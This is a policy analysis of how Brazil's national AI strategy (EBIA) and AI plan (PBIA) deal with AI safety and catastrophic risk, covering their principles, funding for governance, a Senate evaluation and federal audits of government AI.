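# AI safety and catastrophic risk in Brazil's national AI strategy (EBIA) and plan (PBIA)

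## The two documents and the kinds of risk they could address

Brazil's federal AI policy is based on two documents from the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI), neither of which is a law. The 2021 Brazilian AI Strategy (Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial, EBIA) sets out principles and priorities. The Brazilian AI Plan (Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial, PBIA) covers 2024 to 2028 and lists actions, with about R$23 billion in planned spending. Both include passages on ethics, rights and safety, but "AI safety" can cover risks ranging from a hospital program that gives wrong answers to a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

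### The strategy of 2021

The ministry began work on the EBIA in 2019. It hired consultants through a cooperation project with UNESCO to study the likely social and economic effects of AI, compared other countries' strategies, and ran an online public consultation from 12 December 2019 to 3 March 2020 that drew about 1,000 contributions. Marcos Pontes, then the minister, issued the strategy through ministerial order (*portaria*) No. 4.617 of 6 April 2021. MCTI (2021) replaced the annex containing the strategy through order No. 4.979 of 13 July, so the July text supersedes the April one.

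The strategy has nine thematic axes. The first three below are cross-cutting, and the other six concern particular fields. The descriptions follow *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2021), the edition published by the Ministério da Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovações.

- Legislation, regulation and ethical use is about protecting rights, especially against biased algorithms and misuse of personal data, without holding back innovation through hasty rules.
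- AI governance concerns arrangements inside companies and public bodies, such as ethics committees, impact reports and voluntary standards for managing risk.
- International aspects covers Brazil's part in international forums, exchanges of researchers and exports of Brazilian AI.
- Qualifications for a digital future deals with schools and universities, from digital literacy to new degree courses in AI.
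- Workforce and training is about preparing workers for jobs that automation will change or remove.
- Research, development, innovation and entrepreneurship covers funding, and partnerships between universities, companies and the state.
- Application in productive sectors is about the use of AI in industry, farming and services, with help for start-ups and smaller firms.
- Application in government includes a rare numerical target, the use of AI in at least 12 federal public services by 2022.
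- Public security concerns police uses of AI, facial recognition above all, and the limits that privacy and due process place on them.

A *portaria* ranks below a statute. The Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), an evaluation of AI policy by the Senate's science committee, classes the EBIA as an "ato infralegal", an act beneath the level of law. Brazil's constitution lets only a law impose duties on private persons, so companies that train or sell AI are not legally required to follow the EBIA. The strategy can direct the ministry's own work, and MCTI's *Relatório de Acompanhamento* for 2022 records that the ministry has a duty to monitor and evaluate it.

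The wording fits that status, as many of the listed actions begin with verbs such as "stimulate", "promote" and "encourage". Others sound firmer, such as creating a Brazilian AI observatory, but that action has no deadline and names no body to carry it out. The ministry came closest to making demands of companies when it proposed ethical requirements in public tenders, such as a limit on false positives for facial recognition systems that public bodies buy. Even these requirements would bind suppliers through the tender and contract rather than through the strategy. The general data protection law of 2018 (LGPD) already contained binding rules on automated decisions. It entitles people to request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their data. If a company refuses to explain its criteria, the national data protection agency (ANPD) can audit the system for discrimination.

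### The plan of 2024

The PBIA began in March 2024, when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked for an ambitious AI plan. MCTI coordinated the drafting, with support from the Center for Management and Strategic Studies (CGEE). The proposal, the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024) ("AI for the good of all"), came out of six workshops with 300 participants and more than 30 bilateral meetings. The council, which advises the president on science policy, approved the text on 29 July 2024, according to Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, and Lula received it at a national science conference. *Final Version* (2025), a notice from the AI institute of the national scientific computing laboratory (IIA-LNCC), reports that the final version of the plan appeared in June 2025.

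The plan has 31 "immediate impact" actions, most of them small and concrete, such as software that transcribes remote consultations in the public health service. Its 54 "structuring" actions fall under five axes, which Hugo Valadares, an MCTI director, presented to the Chamber of Deputies in August 2025. The descriptions here draw on his *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*.

- Infrastructure and development of AI pays for a supercomputer, renewable energy for computing, research, and language models in Portuguese.
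- Diffusion, training and skills covers scholarships, courses for workers and public information campaigns.
- AI for better public services includes a government-controlled cloud for public data and AI tools for federal agencies.
- AI for business innovation, which has more than half of the money, supports companies, start-ups and data centres.
- Support for regulation and governance of AI includes an observatory, guides to ethical use and a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI.

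Approval by an advisory council did not make the PBIA law either. A working group of ministries and public funding bodies manages the plan, within an interministerial committee on digital transformation that dates from a 2024 decree. According to Valadares, the group monitors progress, may propose changes to the plan and reports once a year. None of these functions lets it compel a ministry to act, let alone a company. The funding is also less firm than the headline figure of R$23 billion suggests. In the proposal, the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia marked R$2.9 billion of ordinary budget funds as a projection that each year's budget has yet to confirm, and more than half of the total is credit. Spending does give the state some leverage that the EBIA lacks, because a public lender or research funder can attach conditions to a loan or grant, but those conditions apply only to the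 organisations that take the money.

The plan is still running. *Infraestrutura ainda é desafio para soberania digital* (Strickland and Borges, September 2026) still put its budget at R$23 billion. A month earlier, the government had announced a R$2.2 billion package that included a Brazilian cloud and a partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek, according to Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador*. The supercomputer is now meant to rank among the world's ten largest, according to InfoMoney's *Brasil terá supercomputador entre os 10 maiores do mundo* (2026), whereas the 2024 proposal aimed for the top five.

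### One policy in two parts

Senate committees evaluate a public policy every year. For 2025, the science committee chose AI, approving a request on 9 July (Senado Federal, 2025). The request came from Senator Marcos Pontes, the former minister who had signed the EBIA, and he also became the evaluation's rapporteur. The evaluation was still critical, rating most of the nine criteria as partly met and risk management as insufficiently met.

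The senators treated the EBIA and the PBIA as a single national policy, with the EBIA as its strategic dimension and the PBIA as its executive one. One reason to treat them together is that the plan's drafters started from the EBIA and material from a later review of it, and turned general aims into programmes and investments. Another is that Brazil had no AI statute in December 2025, so these were the official documents setting out what the executive intended to do. The Senado Federal needed both to judge whether the policy was coherent and whether the state could carry it out, since the EBIA sets out principles without a budget and the PBIA leaves out much of the reasoning about ethics and rights.

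The EBIA and PBIA fit together less closely than the scheme implies. A different government wrote the PBIA and gave more weight to national control over data and technology. The axes also do not correspond one to one. Public security has its own axis in the EBIA but not in the PBIA, and international cooperation, a separate axis in the EBIA, falls under governance and technology partnerships in the PBIA. Reading the documents together is still the fair way to assess their coverage of safety, because it counts commitments made in either one.

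The senators looked to a third text, Bill 2338 of 2023, for binding rules. It would place legal requirements on AI systems in proportion to their risk. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, and a year later it was awaiting a vote in the Chamber of Deputies. The Senado Federal argued that until Congress enacts such a law, the policy depends on administrative acts and lacks stability.

### Three ways of thinking about AI risk

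Trustworthy AI means AI that is lawful, fair, transparent, robust and accountable. The idea comes from principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019 with Brazil's support, and MCTI based the EBIA on them. The term concerns the quality of a system. One PBIA project funds software that ranks chest X-rays by urgency at a hospital in Porto Alegre. Suppose software of this type worked well on images from one machine but badly on images from another, and doctors could not find out why. It would be unreliable and opaque, and a hospital would have good reason not to use it even before any patient was harmed.

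Rights-based risk is the risk that a use of AI will harm people's legal rights, such as by discriminating against them or invading their privacy. For example, a benefits agency might use a model trained on past decisions in which officials wrongly refused many applicants from poor districts. The model might then refuse a woman from one of those districts who qualifies for the benefit, even if it is accurate on average. She needs to be told that a machine took part in the decision, to get an explanation, and to be able to appeal to a person who can reverse it. This approach sorts AI by use, so a program that decides on benefits or arrests needs much more oversight than one that picks advertisements.

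Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, for example through AI-aided weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. The concern centres on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The standard example is a model that makes a person much more likely to succeed with a biological weapon than they would be with textbooks and a search engine. The victims may never have used the system, and an appeal procedure cannot help them. The useful measures are preventive: testing models for dangerous abilities before release, limiting access to them, and protecting them against theft.

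The three overlap. A biased system is also untrustworthy, and work on robustness may help people keep control of advanced AI. But progress on one doesn't always help with another. A frontier model could treat all its users equally, explain its answers clearly and guard their data, and still help one of them make a pathogen. Making the model more reliable would make that help more useful. Sorting by use also misses part of the problem, because a general-purpose model can have a dangerous ability before anyone has chosen a use for it.

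General principles alone are therefore weak evidence that a document pays attention to catastrophic risk. The OECD text that MCTI quotes in the EBIA calls for continuous assessment and management of potential risks and sets no upper limit on their size, so an official could read it as covering biological weapons. A named hazard, a category of highly capable models, or a test that such models must pass would be stronger evidence.

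### The double meaning of "segurança"

Portuguese uses one word, *segurança*, for both safety, which usually means protection from accidents and unintended harm, and security, which usually means protection from deliberate attack. The word appears often in Brazilian AI policy, so searching for it gives a misleading impression of how much of that policy is about AI safety.

In the EBIA, *segurança pública* means policing and *segurança jurídica* means legal certainty, the assurance to investors that the rules are clear. The OECD principle of "robustness, security and safety" becomes "robustez, segurança e proteção", whose terms do not match the English ones one for one. The EBIA also lists a "Relatório de Impacto de Segurança" among the reports that some sectors might need, but does not explain the term. Such a report could cover accidents, hacking or both.

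The word *segurança* is also ambiguous in the PBIA. The plan's vision statement mentions *segurança cibernética*, which plainly means cybersecurity. But its general objective includes the aim to "garantir a segurança e os direitos individuais e coletivos", where the word could mean personal safety, public security or the security of systems. An English summary can hide the ambiguity, as when IIA-LNCC describes the plan's "emphasis on safety and transparency". Only the surrounding text can show which danger is meant.

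### The dates and the technology

The EBIA's public consultation closed in March 2020, and its final text came out 16 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The ministry's examples of recent progress were cancer diagnosis, vehicle automation and games. It would be unreasonable to expect a chapter on frontier models, but the broader idea of catastrophic risk was already available. The ministry listed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 among its international references, and one of those principles calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks from AI.

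MCTI drafted the PBIA in 2024, after the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments discussed the dangers of frontier models. By then language models were a central concern of Brazilian policy, and the plan includes money to build them. The EBIA uses the OECD's definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. In the 2024 proposal, the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia defined AI as systems that learn from large volumes of data to make predictions, classifications, recommendations or decisions. Neither definition mentions generating text or code, and neither distinguishes models by how capable they are. However, the proposal's page on public investment abroad lists the "AI Safety Institute", in English, under the United Kingdom. MCTI therefore knew when it drafted the PBIA that governments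 had begun to set up AI safety bodies, which they had not yet done when the EBIA was written.

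## What the strategy and the plan say about risk

The EBIA and the PBIA both discuss risk at some length. Nearly all the risks they cover are to people's rights, jobs or, in the PBIA, national independence. Neither names a danger from highly capable models.

### The principles of the EBIA

There are five OECD principles behind the EBIA. The descriptions follow the summary by the Ministério da Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovações.

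- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet.
- Human-centred values and fairness: systems should respect the law, human rights, democratic values and diversity, and people should be able to intervene when necessary.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI, understand its results and be able to contest results that harm them.
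- Robustness, security and safety: systems should work reliably throughout their lives, with continuous management of possible risks.
- Accountability: the people and organisations that design and deploy a system should answer for how it works.

The ministry developed some of these much further than others. Its first proposed action is to fund research on fairness, accountability and transparency, but not robustness. None of the EBIA's 73 actions mentions robustness, although one on voluntary standards for managing the risks of AI applications could cover it. Otherwise the strategy addresses the subject only in short remarks, such as advice to test systems periodically and consider security from the design stage.

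The EBIA gives far more attention to human oversight. The ministry's test for whether a machine may make a decision alone is how much a mistake would hurt the person concerned. A human must be able to correct a facial recognition system that wrongly turns a traveller away at a border, because the error restricts that person's freedom of movement. Nobody needs to step in when a screen in a shop mistakes a young professional for a pensioner and shows the wrong advertisement. Oversight here means reviewing a decision about one person, usually after the system has made it. The EBIA does not discuss whether operators could stop an AI system that was pursuing a long task on its own.

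The ministry accepted that developers cannot always explain why a model produced a particular result. For such "closed systems", it recommended keeping records that auditors can trace and being open about what the system can do. It also warned that too much disclosure could confuse people and expose trade secrets.

The EBIA relies mainly on impact assessments to find risks in advance. The Ministério da Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovações listed reports on data protection, human rights and the environment, as well as a "Relatório de Impacto de Segurança" that it did not explain. It also invoked the precautionary principle, which it interpreted as requiring an analysis to identify high-risk applications, such as life-critical uses in health care and the surveillance of public spaces. But it wanted any restrictions to apply only to specific uses and to be proportionate to their risk.

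The EBIA's closest equivalent to a test before release is the regulatory sandbox, a trial of a new product under a regulator's supervision. In the sandbox the ministry proposed for public security, the regulator decides after the trial whether the product may go on the market. However, companies would choose whether to apply, and the trial would address privacy and data protection in policing, not whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a weapon.

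### The harms that the EBIA names

The EBIA's most detailed evidence of harm concerns facial recognition. The strategy cites a Brazilian research centre, CESeC, which counted 151 people whom police in four states arrested with the help of the technology between March and October 2019. Of the 42 whose race was known, 90.5% were black or of mixed race. At a street carnival in Feira de Santana, in Bahia, cameras captured more than 1.3 million faces over four days and set off 903 alerts, which led to 18 executed warrants and 15 arrests. The strategy also cites tests by the US standards institute NIST, which found more false matches for people with African and Asian features than for white Europeans, and more for women than for men.

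The NIST tests are the best evidence of bias in the software, because they measured its mistakes directly. The 42 cases are a small number, and the high share of black people among them could come from whom the police were already looking for as well as from software errors. The carnival figures show that most alerts did not lead to an arrest, but not how many were false matches.

The ministry also worried that crime-prediction software could send officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they would make more arrests and so seem to confirm the prediction. It saw mass collection of images as a threat to privacy, and the general data protection law largely leaves public security to a separate law that Congress had yet to pass. Outside policing, the ministry advised against using AI to monitor children and adolescents.

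The estimates of job losses vary widely. A UN commission put 12% of Brazilian jobs at high risk of automation within five years, while the federal research institute Ipea estimated that 35 million formal workers could lose their jobs to automation by 2050. The Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, simulated the spread of AI over 15 years and projected fewer low-skilled jobs, more skilled ones and higher wages for both groups. The ministry concluded that workers needed training. It also repeated a magazine's list of careers that machines were unlikely to take over. The list began with artists and musicians, and it looks dated now that generative AI can produce images and music.

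### Which of the EBIA's actions are concrete

Critics often call the EBIA vague, and in 2023 the government announced a review to address its shortcomings. The list of actions largely supports this criticism. Only one of the 73 actions, the target for AI in federal services, has both a number and a date. Another is to define indicators, so the ministry published the strategy before deciding how to measure its success.

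Some actions are still specific enough for an outsider to check whether the government has carried them out:

- an impact analysis whenever government AI directly affects citizens or public servants
- a fast procedure for complaints about rights violations in AI decisions
- criteria for human intervention where an automated decision carries a high risk of harm
- a quality control policy for training data
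- a law on data protection in public security

Each of these would protect people from bad decisions or from misuse of their data. The main exception to this pattern is the action on voluntary standards for managing risk, which is also one of the vaguest because it does not specify which risks the standards should cover.

### The PBIA's definition, vision and premises

The final text, MCTI's *AI for the Good of All* (2025), has the same core definition of AI as the July 2024 slides, except that large volumes of data are usual rather than necessary. It then fills a gap in the slides by listing typical characteristics that include generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video and software code, and "general-purpose systems, capable of performing a range of jobs". It also notes that systems can operate with different degrees of autonomy and pursue objectives that nobody has stated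 explicitly. People who worry about catastrophic risk usually start from these features. But the plan attaches no duty or test to them, and its definition covers both a small chatbot and the most capable model in the world.

The plan's vision of "AI for the good of all" has five parts.

- Human-centred and accessible to all: AI should add to human abilities rather than replace them, reach marginalised groups and avoid discriminatory bias.
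- Directed at social, environmental and economic challenges: priorities include health, education and the Amazon, and data centres should use energy and water efficiently.
- Founded on the right to development and national sovereignty: Brazil should have control over its data and critical technologies.
- Transparent, traceable and responsible: people should be able to understand and audit decisions, with protection for privacy, consumers and copyright, and strong cybersecurity.
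- Globally cooperative: countries should share knowledge on fair terms and defend democracy and reliable information.

MCTI also set out ten premises to guide the plan: social well-being, national capacity and skills, technological and data sovereignty, consistency with other government policies, environmental sustainability, diversity, international cooperation, ethics and responsibility, participatory governance, and flexibility. Safety is not a premise of its own. The closest is ethics and responsibility, which MCTI explained as respect for individual rights, privacy and democratic values in compliance with the data protection law.

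MCTI added some typical principles of "responsible AI" under the fourth part of the vision. Reliability means that a system is robust and secure, for example against malicious actions. Privacy and security means protection that "prevents any harm to users and society". That wording is broad enough to include a catastrophe, but nothing in the surrounding text suggests the drafters had one in mind.

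### The risks that concern the PBIA

The plan's chapter on the effects of AI makes the government's worries clearer. One is discrimination, for which MCTI gave the examples of racially biased systems and language models that reinforce stereotypes about women. Another is false information, because it can distort what citizens believe about their society and so weaken democracy. The EBIA came close to discussing false information only in its remarks about how social networks rank and moderate content.

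The ministry was fairly optimistic about work. It argued that societies tend to adapt to new technologies after a period of apprehension, and that retraining can ease the change. According to Serpro's *IA em Ação promove debate sobre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, MCTI official Eliana Azambuja said in February 2025 that people often associate AI with fake news and lost jobs, so the drafters had tried to think about how it could solve national problems. This helps explain why the plan has many more pages on uses of AI than on its dangers.

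Weak cybersecurity appears as a general worry and as the subject of particular actions. Action 31 would improve privacy and information security in federal agencies, and Action 34 would build AI tools that detect attacks on government systems. Both would protect the government's own computers. The plan does not mention the risk that a capable model might help attackers write malicious software.

In the same chapter, MCTI also asks who is legally responsible if a model makes a wrong decision and carries it out by itself. This is the closest the PBIA comes to discussing loss of control over AI. MCTI treats the problem as one of liability, which is useful when an identifiable victim can sue an identifiable company, but liability does less to prevent an accident so large that no company could pay for the damage.

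### Why dependence counts as a risk

Dependence on foreign technology is the risk that most clearly separates the PBIA from the EBIA. The 2021 EBIA treated international ties mainly as an opportunity for research and trade. But the PBIA says Brazil should take precautions against "potential technological curtailment measures", meaning possible restrictions by a foreign government or supplier on Brazil's access to technology.

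Several of the PBIA's actions address the risk of depending on foreign AI, including a government-controlled cloud, language models trained on Brazilian data and a national set of software tools for AI. For example, a public hospital might use a foreign company's model, running on a foreign cloud, to decide which patients doctors should see first. The company could raise its prices or withdraw the product, and its home government could restrict exports. Brazilian officials might be unable to inspect the model, or to correct it if it worked badly in Portuguese. The hospital would then have a safety problem even if the model had been accurate when it was installed.

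*Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) of 2024*, a study from December 2024, examines how far the plan would support "AI sovereignty". It uses a framework by the legal scholar Luca Belli that identifies what a country needs to develop and control its own AI, including data, algorithms, computing capacity, connectivity, electricity, education and cybersecurity. The study matches the money for each of the plan's 54 structuring actions to these needs. In this framework, weakness in one area matters even if the others are strong, because a country with good researchers and plenty of data still depends on outsiders if it has no computers to train a model.

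Planned spending is a good test of a sovereignty policy because a government can easily declare independence as a goal without funding it. But the spending does not necessarily reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. A Brazilian supercomputer will probably contain foreign chips, and the 2026 partnership with Huawei and iFlytek gives Brazil more foreign suppliers without removing its need for them.

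Technological sovereignty would only partly help Brazil manage catastrophic risk. Having its own specialists and computers would make it easier for Brazil to test foreign models, and Action 53 would fund a research network so that the country relies less on outsiders for AI governance. But Brazilian ownership would not make a dangerous model safer, and if Brazil built a frontier model, it would need the same tests and protection against theft as any other.

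### Whether the PBIA is more definite than the EBIA

The PBIA partly addresses the criticism that the EBIA is vague. It numbers its actions, states the problem each one is meant to solve, and gives a spending total for each group of actions. Action 40, for example, is a system for predicting extreme weather, while many of the EBIA's actions would be hard to tell apart from ordinary government activity.

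However, the final edition is in some ways less specific than the slides. For the software that transcribes remote medical consultations, the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia gave a cost of about R$2.5 million, named the health ministry as responsible and expected working models in six months. The final edition leaves out all three details. MCTI said each structuring action would have measurable goals with deadlines, but the annex gives only challenges and expected impacts. MCTI also said it would update the annexes regularly, so details may appear elsewhere.

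The number of immediate impact actions fell from 31 to 27 as internal projects of the state bank Caixa were dropped. MCTI listed "defense, public, and cybersecurity" among the nine areas for these actions, yet none of the 27 appears under that heading. The most direct commitment on safety is Action 51, a proposed centre for research on the risks, security and transparency of AI. The description does not specify whether the centre would study frontier models.

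Researchers comparing the two documents have mostly examined digital sovereignty, while the Senado Federal mainly examined coherence and execution. These are reasonable criteria for judging a national policy, but a policy could meet all of them without addressing the most severe risks.

### A search for catastrophic risk

Searching for particular words is a crude but useful check on a general impression. The table gives hand counts from the Portuguese EBIA of July 2021 and the official English edition of the final PBIA. Translation can affect word choice, so the context matters more than the number.

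| Term | EBIA | PBIA |
|---|---|---|
| *existencial* / existential | 0 | 0 |
| *catastrófico* / catastrophic | 0 | 0 |
| *perda de controle* / loss of control | 0 | 0 |
| *propósito geral* / general-purpose | 0 | 1, in the definition of AI |
| *fronteira* / frontier | 4: one about advanced research, three about borders | 2: the "technological frontier" and the "knowledge frontier" |
| *alinhamento* / alignment | 1, with Brazilian law | Several, mostly with government policies; one concerns models |
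| *armas* / weapons | 2, both about cameras that detect guns | 0 |

The only use of "alignment" that concerns models is in Action 9, on language models in Portuguese. MCTI expected the action to bring AI into closer agreement with "national norms and specificities". In AI safety, alignment usually means making a system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. The two ideas overlap a little because both concern how a model behaves, but a model could follow Brazilian norms in ordinary conversation and still be unsafe when it acts on its own.

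The PBIA presents AI as part of the remedy for pandemics and extreme weather. It mentions pandemics in connection with a robot that disinfects rooms, and extreme weather as something AI could help predict. The passage most likely to refer to risks from AI is a remark that countries should work together on "the mitigation of global risks". MCTI gave no examples of such risks, and the surrounding text is about regulation, data sharing and technical standards.

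Neither the EBIA nor the PBIA explicitly gives officials a task concerning catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to test frontier models would have to rely on the documents' general language about risk. A ministry would find it easier to defend spending on such tests if its own plan mentioned them.

The documents' silence on catastrophic risk is weaker evidence of what the drafters knew or believed. The ministry cited the Asilomar principles in 2021, and the 2024 slides named the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute. The final PBIA omits the institute, and its examples of foreign governance are a White House council, the European Union's AI Office and an older British office. Its timeline of AI ends with a Chinese model that changed the market in 2025 because it cost less to run, so the drafters were following advanced AI, at least as a matter of cost and competition. The texts do not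 show whether they thought catastrophic risk unlikely, gave priority to harms that Brazilians already face, or left the subject to Congress and diplomats.

MCTI could still add work on frontier models without replacing the PBIA. Flexibility is one of the plan's ten premises, and the ministry planned to review the structuring actions periodically as the technology changes.

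## What the plan funds on AI risk and what has been done

In the July 2024 proposal, the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia allocated R$103.25 million of the plan's R$23.03 billion, or about 0.45%, to regulation and governance. That money has to pay for work ranging from ethics guides to Brazil's participation in international meetings.

| Heading | Planned spending, 2024-2028 | Share of total |
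|---|---|---|
| AI for business innovation | R$13.79 billion | 59.9% |
| Infrastructure and development of AI | R$5.79 billion | 25.1% |
| AI for better public services | R$1.76 billion | 7.6% |
| Diffusion, training and skills | R$1.15 billion | 5.0% |
| Immediate impact actions | R$435.04 million | 1.9% |
| Support for regulation and governance of AI | R$103.25 million | 0.45% |

Governance was unlikely to get a large share, because data centres and industrial loans cost more than guides and research, which mostly need people. But the amount is small even compared with single items. The proposal includes a R$92.5 million loan to Take Blip for customer-service chatbots, although the company must repay it.

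A more generous count would include four actions from the public services axis:

- Action 34, AI tools that detect cyberattacks on the government (R$72 million)
- Action 31, privacy and information security in federal agencies (R$41 million)
- Action 24, 25 pilot projects to check the risks and benefits of government AI before agencies use it widely (R$15 million)
- Action 25, an annual survey of AI in the federal government (R$4 million)

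The total would then be about R$235 million, or 1% of the plan's funding. Some research money under other headings could also fund safety work, so the true figure may be higher.

### The five governance actions

The R$103.25 million is divided among Actions 50 to 54.

- Action 50 (R$500,000) is a series of guides to responsible AI from the Ministry of Justice and Public Security. A general guide was due in three months and one for the public sector in six.
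- Action 51 (R$40 million) would create the National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI.
- Action 52 (R$11.75 million) is for the Brazilian AI Observatory (OBIA), which would collect indicators on how Brazil develops and uses AI. It was due to launch within 30 days.
- Action 53 (R$26 million) would set up the research network on AI governance.
- Action 54 (R$25 million) would set up a network of researchers and technical staff to strengthen Brazil's part in international discussions of AI.

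The PBIA's observatory had a deadline, unlike the one the EBIA proposed, but it is meant to measure the spread of AI systems, not to test them. Action 54 could matter for catastrophic risk because governments have discussed frontier models mostly at international meetings, but a better-prepared Brazilian delegation could just as easily spend its time on copyright or trade.

### Action 51

Action 51 is the largest of the five, but only about 0.17% of the plan's funding. Spread evenly over five years, it would come to R$8 million a year. The national science and technology fund (FNDCT) would provide the money as grants, so it is not part of the R$2.9 billion in unconfirmed budget funds.

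The centre would research the risks, *segurança*, transparency and reliability of AI. Its stated aim is to reduce the risks of using and developing AI. Because the aim covers development, the centre could study whether a model helps people make weapons, but it could also spend its whole budget studying biased credit scoring.

The Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia gave the centre no power to demand anything from companies. The centre's researchers could test a model that anyone can download or buy access to, but they would need the developer's cooperation to test one before release.

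The centre was due within 120 days, and a study of AI risks and transparency practices was due six months after that. If the period began when the council approved the proposal on 29 July 2024, the centre was due by late November 2024 and the study by late May 2025. If it began with the final edition of June 2025, the dates were October 2025 and April 2026. The final edition dropped the deadlines, but all these dates have passed.

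It is unclear whether the centre exists, and the evidence is indirect. An MCTI director still listed it among the plan's governance measures in August 2025. In December 2025 the Federal Senate discussed at some length who could audit algorithms in Brazil, without mentioning the centre. The senators suggested giving the audits to the Applied AI Research Centres, a network of ten that MCTI runs with the São Paulo research foundation FAPESP and Brazil's internet steering committee.

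The latest evidence is from 23 November 2026, when Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services, described the government's plans for controlling its own AI. *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) lists five lines of work, including common guidelines, risk reduction and wider ethical assessment, but does not include the national centre for trustworthy AI among them. A working centre would be an odd omission, so it has probably not opened or has not yet done much. This inference rests only on the omission, and a small unit inside a university could have been overlooked.

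The applied research centres could do some of the same work. They have existed since 2020, and their subjects include cybersecurity and AI ethics as well as health, farming and industry. The Senado Federal proposed that they check independently whether systems comply with a future AI law. But they depend on competitive grants and co-funding from companies, and a centre that relied on a company's money would be badly placed to judge that company's product.

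### The August 2026 package

The R$2.2 billion package of August 2026 is 55 times the budget of Action 51. The measures press reports described were a supercomputer, a Brazilian cloud and the partnership with Huawei and iFlytek. None of these is a safety test, a safety evaluation team or a condition on who may train a model.

Action 27, the PBIA's cloud project, would move classified government data to computers that public bodies manage by 2027, at a cost of R$1 billion. This should make it easier to protect the data and keep services running, but it would not address errors in the AI systems that use the data. The gain in independence may also be modest, since Queiroz reported that the cloud Serpro is preparing could continue to use foreign technology.

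The supercomputer could be more useful for safety, but only if someone reserved time on it for testing models.

### What the senators found

The Senate's science committee adapted the Senate's 2015 framework for evaluating public policies. It has nine criteria, each with several questions. The senators answered them by analysing the EBIA, the PBIA, related legislation and what people said at public hearings in 2025. They rated eight criteria as partly met and one, risk management, as insufficiently met.

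- Plans and objectives: the aims are clear, but most lack numerical targets and a baseline to measure progress from.
- Monitoring and evaluation: there is no official set of indicators and no timetable for measuring them.
- Institutional basis: Brazil has no AI law, and no document sets out in detail which body does what.
- Participation: the government holds hearings, but has no regular way of turning what it hears into decisions.
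- Organisational capacity and resources: universities have strong researchers, while the civil service has too few AI specialists.
- Budget planning: the government has published no table showing what it authorised and spent on the policy each year.
- Coordination and coherence: it is unclear what powers the coordinating bodies have over ministries.
- Risk management and internal control: there is awareness of risks but no system for dealing with them.
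- Accountability: there are no standard progress reports, and nobody can impose penalties when something goes wrong.

The budget finding also applies to Action 51. No public account connects spending with results, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of the R$40 million has reached a research centre.

The Senado Federal found that the EBIA and the PBIA recognise ethical, regulatory and operational risks but contain no systematic method for managing them. Risk was considered mainly during drafting, with no clear follow-up once agencies began to carry out the policy. The senators found no well-defined internal controls, which worried them especially in technology contracts, where the supplier knows far more than the agency. They also found no systematic stress tests, no contingency plans for critical failures and no public record of incidents and how agencies had resolved them.

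These findings are about how the government manages its AI policy. The senators did not assess frontier models or the risk that one might help someone build a weapon. A "stress test" here means checking whether the policy would still work under difficult conditions. For instance, if software that sorts benefit claims stopped working, a contingency plan would set out who processes the claims by hand and who tells the applicants.

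The evaluation is fairly good evidence of what the official documents lack, because others can check the same texts. It is weaker evidence of what happens inside agencies, where staff may have unpublished procedures. The senators gave no scoring rule, so the line between "partly" and "insufficiently" met depends on their judgement, and their description of the gaps is more informative than the rating.

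The senators proposed a formal system for managing algorithmic risks, with minimum guidelines, clear responsibilities, technical audits and plans for responding rapidly to serious failures. Only part of this appears in their six recommendations to the president. The fourth calls for a permanent coordinating body across ministries, and the fifth for further rules on algorithmic audits and impact assessments. The others concern public indicators, funding for the research centres, training, and incentives for companies whose products meet ethical and technical standards. None mentions contingency plans, although the senators had just criticised the government for not having any.

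### The comptroller's audit and the government's own AI

Nearly a year later, the federal comptroller's office (Controladoria-Geral da União, CGU) reached a similar conclusion about AI in government. The CGU audits federal agencies and investigates corruption. Nogueira (2026), in *CGU cobra regras obrigatórias e transparência para uso de inteligência artificial*, reported on 24 November that CGU auditors had found weak rules that differed from one public body to another. The CGU called for mandatory rules and more transparency. The government's digital secretariat replied that it was already preparing a single policy.

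Dweck had announced a day earlier that 78 federal bodies were running more than 300 AI systems, up from 182 in 2025, and that another 600 were in development. In 2025 only 44 bodies had their own guidelines. According to Queiroz, Dweck did not give a newer figure or say how many systems had undergone a formal risk assessment.

The government has moved faster on training. Action 26 of the PBIA aimed to train 115,000 federal employees by 2026, and Dweck reported that more than 250,000 public employees had taken part in AI courses. The two figures may cover different groups of people, and Dweck did not say how many had learned to audit an algorithm or supervise automated decisions.

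The lack of common rules will matter more as the systems begin to act on their own. Existing chat services answer questions about 44 public policies. Dweck announced that two more services were ready to launch, which will let citizens change government records by talking to an AI system. Queiroz points out that a mistake in such an operation can alter an application or a public record, rather than just misinform someone. Dweck did not name the two services or explain how officials would detect and reverse mistakes. The minister also said the chat services had been trained to make no errors, but gave no accuracy figures.

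The data protection law and information security rules already apply to government AI, and Dweck's ministry adopted an AI governance policy in April 2026. But as of 23 November the general policy for the federal executive was still in preparation. Dweck left open whether it would require a risk assessment for every system, cover systems already in use or include independent inspection.

The CGU issued an internal AI policy with 32 articles on 2 December 2026 (Queiroz, *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas*, 4 December 2026). Officials must review AI output, with more care where the risk is greater, and remain personally responsible for their decisions. Staff must keep checking the quality of each system until the CGU retires it and, where possible, keep records that let auditors trace the data behind its results. Systems already in use or in development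 have 180 days to comply.

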